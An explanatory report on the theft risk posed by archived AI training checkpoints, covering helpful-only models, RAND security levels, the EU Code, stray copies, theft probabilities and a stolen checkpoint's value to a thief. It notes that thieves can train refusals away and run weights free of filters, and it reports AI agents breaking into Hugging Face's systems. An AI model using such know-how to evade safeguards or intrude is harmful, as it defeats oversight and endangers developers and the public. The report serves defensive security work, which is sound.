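# Theft and Misuse Risks of Archived AI Model Checkpoints

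## What a training run leaves behind, and why it is kept

A large language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the network predicts text and solves problems well. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, and training one takes months on thousands of processors. During training, the software saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The developer therefore ends up with earlier and alternative versions of the model in storage, as well as the version it offers to users.

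Those stored copies are worth stealing. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, describes weights as the product of nearly everything expensive about a model, from computing power to training data. To run a stolen model, a thief needs only the weights, suitable hardware and the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. A leak is also permanent. By 2024 RAND knew of at least one leading model, and possibly a second, that had leaked and could not be recovered.

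### One run from start to finish

Developers rarely publish the intermediate products of a large training run, such as one for a model with one trillion parameters (weights), so the details have to come from the few that do. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the training of six open models, the largest with about 379 billion parameters.

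Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in trillions of words of web pages, code and scientific writing, and the software saves a checkpoint at regular intervals. The K2 flagship saved about 1,800 checkpoints over 450,000 pretraining steps, or one about every 250 steps. The team deletes most older checkpoints but keeps one, usually every 5,000 steps, for evaluation. A scheduled job also copies completed checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage. With the same routine, the imagined run would finish pretraining with about 90 increasingly capable milestone checkpoints, none of which would have had any refusal training.

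Pretraining produces the base model, which continues text fluently but has not been trained to converse, follow instructions or refuse. This boundary is not always sharp. The K2 Team averaged four late checkpoints into one, then trained the result on about 1.9 trillion tokens (word fragments) of more carefully chosen data, a stage developers call mid-training. That data included records of AI agents at work, written in the model's chat format. A file with "base" in its name may therefore already follow instructions to some degree, and an archive's keeper should test it before assuming otherwise.

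Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, the model trains on example requests with good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training favours whatever scored well. Both stages leave checkpoints, and a run can split into several models at this point. For its flagship model, the K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five separate experts in fields such as search and scientific reasoning, merged their weights into one model within minutes, and finished with a round of instruction tuning. An archive of that run could hold all five experts as well as the merged model. These late checkpoints deserve particular attention because the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that gains in ability increasingly come from post-training.

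During post-training, a developer may split the run into two branches and add refusal training to only one, which becomes the release model. The other becomes a helpful-only model, which follows harmful instructions as readily as harmless ones. Developers make helpful-only models for testing, because a tester who wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon learns little if the model refuses to answer. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, calls for developers to give evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards, and gives the helpful-only model as an example. The Code does not require developers to create such a model, but those that already have one have a continuing reason to keep it accessible.

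The K2 Team published 380 checkpoints across the six models, including 68 for its flagship. Theft of these checkpoints is not a concern because anyone can download them. A developer that keeps its weights secret may hold a similar number and has to guard all of them.

### Weights and training state

A checkpoint may contain only the model's weights or the full training state, which is much larger. The weights are enough to run the model, but resuming training exactly where it stopped also requires the values kept by the optimizer, the algorithm that sets how far each weight moves at each step. The usual optimizer, Adam, stores two numbers for every weight: a running average of recent gradients (the direction in which the weight should move) and a running average of their squares. The full state also includes a master copy of the weights at 32-bit precision, because the 16-bit numbers used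 for most of the arithmetic are too coarse to register very small updates.

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, a system for saving checkpoints faster, give the sum. For one trillion parameters it runs as follows.

| Part of the training state | Bytes per parameter | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 2 TB |
| 32-bit master copy | 4 | 4 TB |
| Optimizer: average gradient | 4 | 4 TB |
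| Optimizer: average squared gradient | 4 | 4 TB |
| Total | 14 | 14 TB |

*LLMTailor* (2026), which describes a tool for trimming checkpoints, also finds that a full checkpoint takes at least seven times the space of the 16-bit model. The final weights of the K2 flagship take up 758 GB, almost exactly 2 bytes per parameter. Developers also make compressed versions that are cheaper to run. At one byte per parameter, the trillion-parameter model shrinks to about 1 TB.

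Ninety milestones would fill about 1.26 petabytes as full training states and 180 TB as weights alone, so storage costs already give developers a reason to discard the optimizer values of older checkpoints. The evidence that this also improves security, by leaving a thief able to run the model but not improve it, is weak. Resuming training without the optimizer values can cause spikes and noisy updates, as *LLMTailor* notes, but a competent thief could do what the K2 Team did halfway through pretraining. The team discarded the optimizer values, raised the learning rate (the size of each update) gradually over 1,000 steps, and trained for another 240,000.

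### Refusal training, and the safeguards outside the file

Refusal training works like the rest of post-training. The developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for refusing. This adjusts the weights so that the model tends to refuse such requests, but much of the knowledge it gained in pretraining remains. Every copy of the release model includes the adjusted weights, although a thief who has them can train the refusals away.

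Copying a model's weights does not copy the filters around it. A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that checks a user's request before it reaches the main model, or the answer before it reaches the user, and blocks what it classifies as dangerous. Filters run on the developer's servers, as do the systems that log use, limit the number of requests and close abusive accounts. The Code's safety chapter lists refusal fine-tuning, the filtering of inputs and outputs, and restricting access to vetted users as separate safeguards. Of these safeguards, a copied weight file contains only the refusal fine-tuning, which is why RAND considers it "eminently feasible" to abuse stolen weights without restriction or monitoring.

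The release model is already more dangerous in a thief's hands than on the developer's own service, because the thief can run it without the service's filters. An archived checkpoint without refusal training lacks a second safeguard. The loss of the filters should not be counted as a risk of archiving, since it happens when any weights are stolen.

### Why developers keep checkpoints

The most pressing reason to keep checkpoints is that training often breaks down. Han and colleagues report that Meta had 466 interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3, of which 419 were unexpected hardware failures, nearly eight a day. Without a recent training state, the run would lose all its progress each time. Developers also return to earlier states on purpose when training becomes unstable. The K2 flagship's pretraining included 40 rollbacks of more than one save interval, the longest of 4,217 steps,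 and one rollback of the team's 7-billion-parameter model went back 22,124 steps out of 1.1 million. Recovery therefore requires many recent training states and very few old ones. Once a run has finished and the developer has checked the result, this reason mostly no longer applies.

Researchers want older checkpoints because they can help show when a fault arose during training, which the finished model may not reveal. *Coopshift* (2026) compares base, instruction-tuned and aligned checkpoints from seven model families and finds that post-training worsens a failure of cooperation between models that it calls the "memory curse". That comparison needed only three checkpoints per family, but studies of how abilities develop over a whole run need far more. The *SwaFlow* (2026) release offers 386 full training states, any of which other researchers can evaluate or resume. Both projects rely on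 openly released models, so they show that older checkpoints have scientific value but do not settle how many a frontier developer should keep.

Audits are a related reason to keep checkpoints. An outsider who doubts a developer's account of how a model was trained can test checkpoints from the stages in question, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) gives this as a reason for releasing weights from every major stage of that model's training. The Code's safety chapter has developers keep documentation of a model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, but this does not include the weights, so the Code is not a strong argument for keeping every old checkpoint for auditors.

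Finally, when a developer withdraws a model from service, the weights are the only complete record of it. Documentation cannot reproduce its answers, and repeating the training would be expensive and would not produce quite the same model. Scientists may want to repeat published experiments on it, and some developers have promised to preserve the models they retire. These are reasons to keep the release model, but they lend little support to keeping the hundreds of files that preceded it.

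### RAND's levels and the EU Code

The protection an archive needs depends on who might attack it. RAND sorts attacks into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines a security level, SL1 to SL5, as the protection needed against each. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study of how to protect research know-how, reuses the same categories.

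| Category | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers seizing an opportunity | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates; insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an employee with fewer resources but real access | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
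| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups, in routine operations | About 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | About 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The levels are cumulative. RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart the matching attacks, but for SL5 it says only that one could plausibly make the claim. In 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. The levels rest on expert judgement from 32 interviews and a series of workshops, and the experts agreed much more about the lower levels than the higher ones. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The scale is most useful as a common vocabulary, and a claim to have reached SL4 warrants more scrutiny than a claim to have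 reached SL2.

The second framework is the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, and the European Commission received the final version on 10 July 2025, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Signing is voluntary and gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed it would apply to five to fifteen companies. The Commission began enforcing the Act's rules for these models on 2 August 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A law firm's summary, WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), lists the Commission's new powers: it can demand information, obtain access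 to models, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For models already on the market when the rules first applied in August 2025, enforcement begins in August 2027.

The Code's safety chapter defines "model" to include versions of the most advanced model with few or no safeguards, so a helpful-only copy counts. Developers must secure a model until they publish its weights or securely delete them, even if they retire it first. The chapter exempts any version less capable than some model whose weights are already public, so an old checkpoint may become exempt as open models improve. Each developer sets its own security goal, but the goal must account for insiders and for outside groups described in almost the same terms as RAND's OC3, with ten experienced professionals, several months, and up to €1 million.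 In practice, this suggests a minimum near SL3.

Neither framework specifies which checkpoints a developer should keep. The release model must be stored for as long as the developer offers it, and it could be stolen whether or not there is an archive. Whoever manages the archive therefore has to assess what every other file adds to the danger that the release model's weights already pose.

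## How extra copies change the chance of theft

To estimate how much an archive adds to the risk of theft, its keeper first has to know how many copies exist and where they are. There are usually more copies than checkpoints. Each checkpoint that the K2 Team backed up to the cloud existed in two copies, and every later use of a file can create another.

### Where stray copies come from

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, which it calls attack vectors, in nine categories. One category covers attacks that go around the main security system, including the use of "additional (less secure) copies" of sensitive data. Some of these copies are made deliberately, such as a backup or a research team's local copy, but the security team does not know about them or has not protected them properly. Others are left behind by accident, and RAND's examples are training checkpoints and temporary copies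 that a researcher forgot to delete.

Evaluation clusters are likely to hold leftover copies of checkpoints. To test a checkpoint, a program typically copies the weights onto the machines that will run it. The weights stay on those machines' disks after the test unless someone has written a clean-up step. A team that tests all ninety milestones of a trillion-parameter run could leave ninety sets of weights on machines with different administrators and looser rules than the archive.

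Researchers also create new files that are effectively copies of a checkpoint. Fine-tuning a checkpoint (training it further on a small dataset) usually produces a new set of weights as large as the original, and compressing one produces a smaller file that keeps most of the model's abilities. An inventory of only exact duplicates would leave out both kinds of file.

Backup software copies whatever is on a disk, so a checkpoint deleted from the cluster can remain in last month's backup. RAND cites Uber, which kept backups of user databases in a less secure environment outside its main systems, where attackers exploited them. RAND also found several companies that threw away hard drives without properly destroying the data on them.

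Outside partners hold the remaining copies. They include cloud companies, safety evaluators and customers who run a model on their own machines. The EU Code's safety chapter, on the Future of Life Institute page, tells developers to weigh the security risks of the access they give evaluators. An evaluator can often work on the developer's servers without receiving the weights. If the developer sends a copy, it no longer controls the machine that stores the file, who uses that machine or whether the file is deleted.

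### Searching for copies and registering them

RAND's rules for copying model weights start at SL2. Weights must stay on servers and off laptops, and nobody may turn them into "an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system". The developer must either block copies that break the rules or regularly search its network for them. RAND also wants all copies kept on a small number of monitored systems, because many other protections depend on this.

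The EU Code's security appendix addresses the same problem by calling for a secure internal registry of every device and location that stores an unreleased model's weights, and for alerts when someone copies weights to a device the developer does not manage. A developer that signs the Code and aims for SL3 therefore needs the registry as well as RAND's block or search.

Blocking copies is better than searching for them where it is practical, because a search finds a copy only after it has existed for a while. Searches can also miss copies. A hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, identifies exact duplicates, but a compressed or fine-tuned version has a different hash. Few other things in a company's storage take up 2 TB, so size is a useful clue, but training software often splits a checkpoint into many smaller files. A search of the developer's network also cannot reach a partner's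 machines, where the developer relies on a contract and the partner's assurances. Access logs provide a cross-check, because every complete read of a checkpoint should match either a registered copy or a job that finished and deleted its files.

The Code specifies which places the registry must cover but not what each entry should contain. To estimate the risk and act on it, the keeper needs at least the following.

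| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Identity | Training run, step or stage, number format, hash, and whether the file holds weights alone or the full training state |
| Parent | The file from which someone copied, compressed or fine-tuned this one |
| Safeguards | Whether the model has had refusal training |
| Location | Storage system, account, data centre, and the company that runs it |
| Readers | Every person and program able to read the file, including those who never do |
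| Routes | Networks, transfer jobs and backups that can carry the file elsewhere |
| Key | Which encryption key opens the file, and which system holds that key |
| Owner and purpose | A named person, and the reason for keeping the copy |
| Expiry | The date on which the owner must delete the copy or justify it again |
| Last check | When someone last confirmed that the copy, or its deletion, matches the entry |

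The registry's entries for location, readers and routes matter most for estimating the chance of theft, because they show which copies a thief could take in a single break-in. They would also show a thief which copies are least protected, so the registry needs nearly as much protection as the weights.

### From one vault to fifty places

The chance that a thief takes at least one file depends mainly on how many separate ways there are to reach the files. Suppose a developer keeps its checkpoints in one well-guarded store with a 1 percent chance of a breach each year. A thief who gets in can take one file or fifty, so adding fifty checkpoints leaves the yearly chance of any theft near 1 percent. If the store already held the release model's master copy, the developer faced that risk before it archived any checkpoints.

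Now suppose that fifty copies sit in fifty other places, each with its own 0.5 percent chance of a theft in a year. If the thefts are independent, meaning that one makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance that a single place gets through the year safely is 0.995. The chance that all fifty do is 0.995 multiplied by itself fifty times, or about 0.778. Multiplying by the vault's 0.99 gives about 0.771, so the chance of at least one theft is

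1 − 0.99 × 0.995^50 ≈ 0.23, or 23 percent.

These figures are only illustrative. RAND scores each attack from 1 to 5 by how likely a single operation using it is to succeed, and those scores cannot be converted into a yearly rate. Repeating the calculation for other arrangements shows which assumptions matter.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| Vault only, with any number of files | 1% |
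| Vault and 1 other place at 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Vault and 10 other places at 0.5% each | 6% |
| Vault and 50 other places at 0.5% each | 23% |
| Vault and 50 other places at 2% each | 64% |

The 0.5 percent figure is a low estimate for stray copies, since it makes each half as likely to be stolen as the vault's contents. It could be justified because a thief may not know a stray copy exists and would gain only one file from it. However, RAND is concerned that such copies get less monitoring and protection than the main one. If each stray copy has a 2 percent chance of being stolen, twice that of the vault, a theft somewhere becomes more likely than not.

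The risk from a copy also depends on how long it exists. If the risk is even over the year, a copy with a 0.5 percent annual chance of theft adds about 0.01 percent if someone deletes it after a week, and about 5 percent if it is forgotten for ten years. An enforced expiry date can therefore remove most of the risk of a temporary copy without stopping the work that needs it.

### Are the thefts independent?

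The 23 percent figure rests on the strong assumption that the thefts are independent. With the same individual risks, the total could be as low as 1 percent if stray copies were stolen only in years when the vault was also breached, or as high as 26 percent, the sum of the individual risks, if no two thefts ever fell in the same year. Because 23 percent is close to the top of that range, any weakness the places share will tend to lower the total.

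Places run by one company usually share weaknesses. They may use the same login service, cloud provider or administrators. RAND reports that a 2022 breach of Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, gave the hacking group Lapsus$ access to 366 companies. If half of each stray copy's risk came from one shared cause, the total chance of theft would fall from 23 to about 13 percent, but that shared failure would expose all fifty copies at once.

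Attackers also cause thefts to cluster. A group that has chosen a particular developer will probably try one storage location after another until something works, so a year with one theft is more likely to have a second. Because such a group looks for the weakest location, the average protection across fifty locations is a poor measure of how well the developer would withstand it.

A different kind of dependence makes the example too optimistic, because a break-in at a weak location can help a thief reach a strong one. According to RAND, the attackers who hacked the Sands casino company first broke into a poorly protected test server, then extracted a senior engineer's credentials and used them to compromise the rest of the network. If the administrators of an evaluation cluster can also log in to the vault, the cluster raises the vault's own chance of theft above 1 percent, and the simple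 formula omits that increase.

The 23 percent figure is illustrative, and a developer with fifty stray copies could face a much lower or higher chance of theft. The more reliable finding is that adding a file to an existing vault changes that chance very little, while adding a new place, with its own administrators and connections, can change it a good deal. The keeper should therefore group the registry's entries by place, people and route, and count the groups. In the example, moving fifty scattered copies into ten places cuts the total chance of theft from 23 to 6 percent without deleting any checkpoints, provided the ten places are no less secure than the original fifty.

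### The costs of keeping everything in one vault

A thief who breaches the vault can take every file in it. If each of fifty files in the vault has a 1 percent chance of being stolen in a year, the average loss is half a file a year, compared with a quarter of a file if the fifty are scattered and each has a 0.5 percent chance. Scattering therefore reduces the average number of files stolen, even though it makes at least one theft far more likely.

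The better measure depends on how much a thief gains from a second file after stealing the first. If the files are successive checkpoints of one model, a thief who has the best one gains little from the rest, so the chance that at least one file is stolen is the better guide. If one of the files is a helpful-only model, the keeper should also assess the risk to that file separately. Its chance of being stolen depends on where its own copies are, not on how many other files the archive holds. The keeper should make as few copies of it as possible and store it in a separate compartment of the vault, with its own key and a short list of people allowed to read it.

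The vault's 1 percent chance of theft will also rise if more projects use the archive. Each project that uses old checkpoints brings in more people, programs and transfer jobs, and any of these could give a thief a way in. Fifty files that ten teams use every week are therefore more exposed to theft than fifty files that nobody opens.

Frequent transfers also make a theft harder to notice. RAND expects the size of the largest models to help defenders, because terabytes of data are hard to move unseen. Size helps most when an archive rarely sends data out. If an archive sends twenty 2 TB checkpoints to evaluation clusters every month, a thief who takes one more adds only 5 percent to the traffic. A cap on outgoing data would have to be high enough to allow the legitimate transfers. The archive's operator can regain some of the advantage by matching each transfer to an approved request, and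 more by running tests next to the archive so that the weights do not have to leave.

### The record of leaks and thefts

The two leaks RAND referred to in 2024 were of Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. Meta had been giving LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, and in early March 2023 they appeared online for anyone to download. The Mistral model leaked in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and blamed an employee of a customer that had received early access. In both cases, the developer had knowingly sent the weights outside the company, and no one needed to break into the developer's own storage.

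In the third early case, in 2023, Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally made 38 TB of confidential data public. RAND attributes this to an access token, a code that grants entry to cloud storage, that covered more data than intended. The data included backups of employees' workstations, with passwords and keys, and more than 30,000 internal messages. RAND does not mention any model weights, but 38 TB is the size of 19 checkpoints with a trillion parameters each, and a single wrong permission exposed it all. Of more than 20,000 American data breaches in public records, RAND reports that over 11 percent involved an organisation accidentally disclosing its own information.

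Bengio and colleagues nevertheless found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The difference is largely one of definition, since the LLaMA and Mistral weights leaked through people who had received them legitimately, and the Microsoft case was an exposure with no known theft of weights. The distinction matters to anyone measuring how often hackers succeed, but much less to an archive's keeper, who cannot recover the weights in either case and should count both.

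The lack of confirmed thefts is also only weak evidence that the most capable attackers have stolen nothing. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said the great majority of top-level state operations they knew of had never become public.

Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for more than 10,000 business customers, discovered on 6 October 2026 that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on 9 November that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. (Secrets are passwords and other codes that grant access to systems.) A Taiwanese report, *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), describes the models as incomplete weights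 that the hackers accessed without permission. It adds that the company had said in its first notice that it found no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, so developers should not treat such early findings as final.

A second breach came through a supplier. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that attackers hit an outside cloud provider on 23 October and used it the next day to reach Fireworks' development machines. There they ran their own program and gained access to more customer data. Because the first breach began with internal credentials, stronger protection against it would not necessarily have stopped the second.

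The Fireworks case is the closest public example of a theft of intermediate checkpoints. "Incomplete models" could mean models still in training or files with parts missing, and it is unclear from the company's statement how capable the models were or whether the attackers took usable copies. The case is good evidence that criminals can reach unfinished models at an outside host, but it does not show that anyone has stolen the weights of a leading developer's most advanced model.

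Several other incidents in 2026 were reported as AI theft or leaks but did not involve weight files. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes an accusation that companies used networks of accounts to extract abilities from Anthropic's Claude. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three American security agencies warned in September of similar campaigns by six Chinese firms. This technique, distillation, trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. RAND counts it among the ways to copy a model, but an archive adds little to this risk because a thief cannot distil a checkpoint that answers no queries.

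Anthropic also had two accidental disclosures and a case of unauthorised use. In March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* that the company had left internal documents in an unsecured data store. A default setting had made nearly 3,000 uploaded files public, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning*. A packaging error separately released 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In April, Fortune (2026) covered a report that outsiders were using Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model, through a vendor's systems, which let them use the model but did not give them its weights. No checkpoint was stolen in these incidents, but a similar default setting, packaging error or vendor account could expose an archive.

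Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that in July an autonomous system of AI agents broke into part of the company's infrastructure, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. The agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no tampering with its public models. Attackers who can automate an entire intrusion can probably also search many storage locations with little effort. That would make a forgotten copy less likely to stay safe just because few people know about it, which is another reason to doubt the 0.5 percent figure.

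### Are archived models easier to steal than deployed ones?

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) says that a model used only inside a company is probably no easier for an outsider to steal than one offered to the public, and may be harder. It gives this as its reason for concentrating on insiders and on misbehaviour by the models themselves. This is a serious argument against paying so much attention to unreleased models. The claim is plausible because a popular released model runs on many servers and answers requests from the internet all day, while an internal model typically runs on fewer machines and has fewer users.

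In a well-kept archive, a checkpoint is encrypted in a vault and may go months without being loaded, so there is no running server for an attacker to exploit. If the same vault already holds the release model's master copy, the archived files give attackers almost no new ways to break in.

But the argument compares one model with another, while an archive adds to the risk from the release model. If the release model's servers had a 3 percent chance of a theft each year and a separate archive had a 1 percent chance, adding the archive would still raise the chance of at least one theft from 3 to about 4 percent. Archives may also keep their files for years, while internal use before a release lasts only weeks or months in the examples that Delaney and colleagues give, such as about six months for GPT-4 and at least six weeks for Claude Mythos Preview.

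The argument also does not account for insiders, whom the same guide treats as a main threat. Employees are the most likely to know that an old checkpoint is still on a test machine, and some may have a legitimate reason to read it. The guide's comparison therefore works for checkpoints in a vault with few readers and a complete registry, but not for copies left on evaluation clusters or with outside partners, which may have weaker protection than the release model and nobody checking whether they are still there.

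## What a stolen intermediate checkpoint is worth

A thief can run a stolen checkpoint as it is or continue training it. Its value therefore depends on what the model can already do and how much training it saves. Anyone able to run the model can use its present abilities, but the saved training matters only to a thief with the processors, data and engineers to continue, so a half-trained checkpoint may be nearly useless to a criminal group but worth millions of dollars to a rival developer.

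### What a scaling law predicts

Developers track pretraining by the loss, a number that falls as the model gives higher probability to the words that actually come next in unfamiliar text. A scaling law is a formula for how the loss depends on the size of the model and the amount of data. The best-known one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and usually goes by the name of Chinchilla, the model its developers trained to test it:

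L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and the other two terms are the loss added by having a limited amount of each. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632, or about 1.937.

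Those constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 data points from a chart in the original paper and found that the published formula fitted them badly. The original team had rounded the constants too much, and their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The table applies both sets of constants to a model trained on only part of its data.

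| Share of the data | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants | Pretraining left to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.937 | 1.974 | None |
| 90% | 1.942 | 1.977 | 10% |
| 50% | 1.972 | 1.996 | 50% |
| 10% | 2.084 | 2.073 | 90% |

Both versions predict that the second half of the run improves the loss only slightly. With the 2024 constants, the loss falls by 0.078 as training goes from 10 to 50 percent of the data, and by another 0.022 over the second half. Because loss is a logarithm, a gap of 0.022 means the half-trained model gives the correct next token about 2 percent less probability, on average, than the finished one.

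The gap is probably smaller still for many current models. Chinchilla was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers now go far beyond this ratio to get small models that are cheap to run. If the 70-billion-parameter model were trained on 14 trillion tokens, the corrected formula would predict a loss difference of only 0.009 between using half the data and using all of it.

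The formula's predictions are not very reliable to the third decimal place. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main conclusions hold under different ways of counting parameters, but *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions get worse as it is extrapolated to larger runs. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the formula's treatment of model size and data as separate effects. On a model held back for testing, the formula's typical error was 0.0174, nearly as large as the 0.022 gap in the example. A version that lets size and data interact cut the error to 0.0056.

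### Why a mid-run checkpoint does worse at first

The 2022 study fitted its formula to the final losses of completed runs. The 50 percent row therefore describes a run planned to stop at 700 billion tokens. A checkpoint saved when a longer run passes 700 billion tokens will have a higher loss, because the run's learning rate is still high at that point.

A high learning rate makes fast progress but keeps pushing the weights away from their best values, so developers lower it near the end of training. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) compares this to travelling down a steep river valley, where a high rate moves the model along the valley and lowering it stops the model from bouncing between the walls. In *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025), lowering the rate improved the loss of this less common type of model by a steady 2.45 percent. Ajroldi and colleagues found that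 in standard models the improvement grows with model size and tends to grow later in training. If 2.45 percent held in the Chinchilla example, the half-run checkpoint would start about 0.05 above the loss in the table, which is more than twice the gain from the second half of the data.

A thief with enough processors can lower the learning rate without completing the original run. Ajroldi and colleagues lower it over the last 20 percent of a run's tokens. On that schedule, a checkpoint at 700 billion tokens is four-fifths of the way through an 875-billion-token run and needs another 175 billion. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so finishing this shorter run takes one-eighth as many operations as the original pretraining. The corrected formula predicts a final loss of 1.988, against 1.974 for the full run, provided the thief has data of similar quality. Training the same model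 from scratch would take five times as many operations as completing the stolen one.

One-eighth of a training run may still be a great deal of computation. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an Anthropic co-founder wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 had each taken fewer than 10^26 operations. One-eighth of 10^26 is about 21 times Chinchilla's entire pretraining, which took about 5.9 × 10^23 operations. Most criminal groups could not do that much computation, but a large AI company or a state with its own data centres could.

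### When abilities appear

Loss is a poor guide to whether a checkpoint is dangerous, because it averages over every kind of text. Text about growing pathogens or breaking into networks makes up a tiny share of the total, so a model could learn a lot about either while its average loss barely changes. Abilities can also appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the view that a model does no better than chance at a hard task until its loss falls below a threshold, although researchers disagree about how much of this pattern comes from how they measure success.

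Researchers can test abilities directly on openly released checkpoints. The most useful series is OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B has a public checkpoint roughly every 4 billion tokens, while Apertus-8B, a Swiss model trained on 15 trillion tokens, has one every 210 billion.

Models develop the simplest abilities very early in training. In three models with about a billion parameters each, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found that about the first 2 percent of training was enough to form the internal mechanisms for tasks such as continuing a repeated pattern. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 simple tasks through the first trillion tokens of training in OLMo models, the older Pythia series and two others. The models learned copying first, followed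 by string operations and finding facts in a passage, then logic and simple world knowledge, and finally multi-step arithmetic. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order.

An early checkpoint of a large model can have abilities that a finished small model lacks. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested whether OLMo 2 models could find the right label for an item from its category. The 7-billion-parameter model could do this by 630 billion tokens, about a sixth of the way through pretraining, but the 1-billion-parameter model never learned it, even after 4 trillion tokens.

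These tasks are far simpler than anything a thief would want help with. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer measure. It tested models on writing step-by-step instructions for 7,000 practical goals, such as maintaining a turnstile or selling a share of an apartment. The table gives the percentage of instructions that a judging model found free of any mistake serious enough to prevent success.

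| Stage | OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of pretraining | 1.8 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| 10% of pretraining | 12.3 | 16.0 | 22.0 |
| 40% of pretraining | 12.5 | 17.9 | 25.5 |
| End of pretraining | 17.7 | 21.6 | 31.0 |
| After mid-training | 35.5 | 24.9 | 38.3 |
| After post-training | 40.6 | 30.2 | 43.2 |

A tenth of the way through pretraining, OLMo 3 32B scored half as high as the finished model. Progress then slowed until mid-training, which doubled the score of OLMo 2 32B. A keeper estimating a checkpoint's value should therefore give more weight to whether it predates mid-training than to whether it comes from 60 or 90 percent of the way through pretraining. The benchmark covers ordinary tasks, and the judging model agreed with people only 80.5 percent of the time, so the scores are better evidence of how the stages rank than of any particular danger.

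The same experiment shows that loss can be an unreliable guide to a checkpoint's score. Chang and colleagues ranked nine checkpoints from each run by score, and again by loss, which measures how well they predicted the text of the correct instructions. The two rankings nearly matched for the smallest model, with a correlation of 0.97, but the correlation was only 0.23 for OLMo 2 32B.

### How much comes from post-training

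Post-training added about 5 points to each score in the table, but it can add far more in mathematics and programming. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the clearest example because it applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without instruction tuning. The training rewarded correct, properly formatted answers to problems that a program could check. It raised the score of the model, called R1-Zero, from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. During training, the model also began to write much longer solutions and to check its own work.

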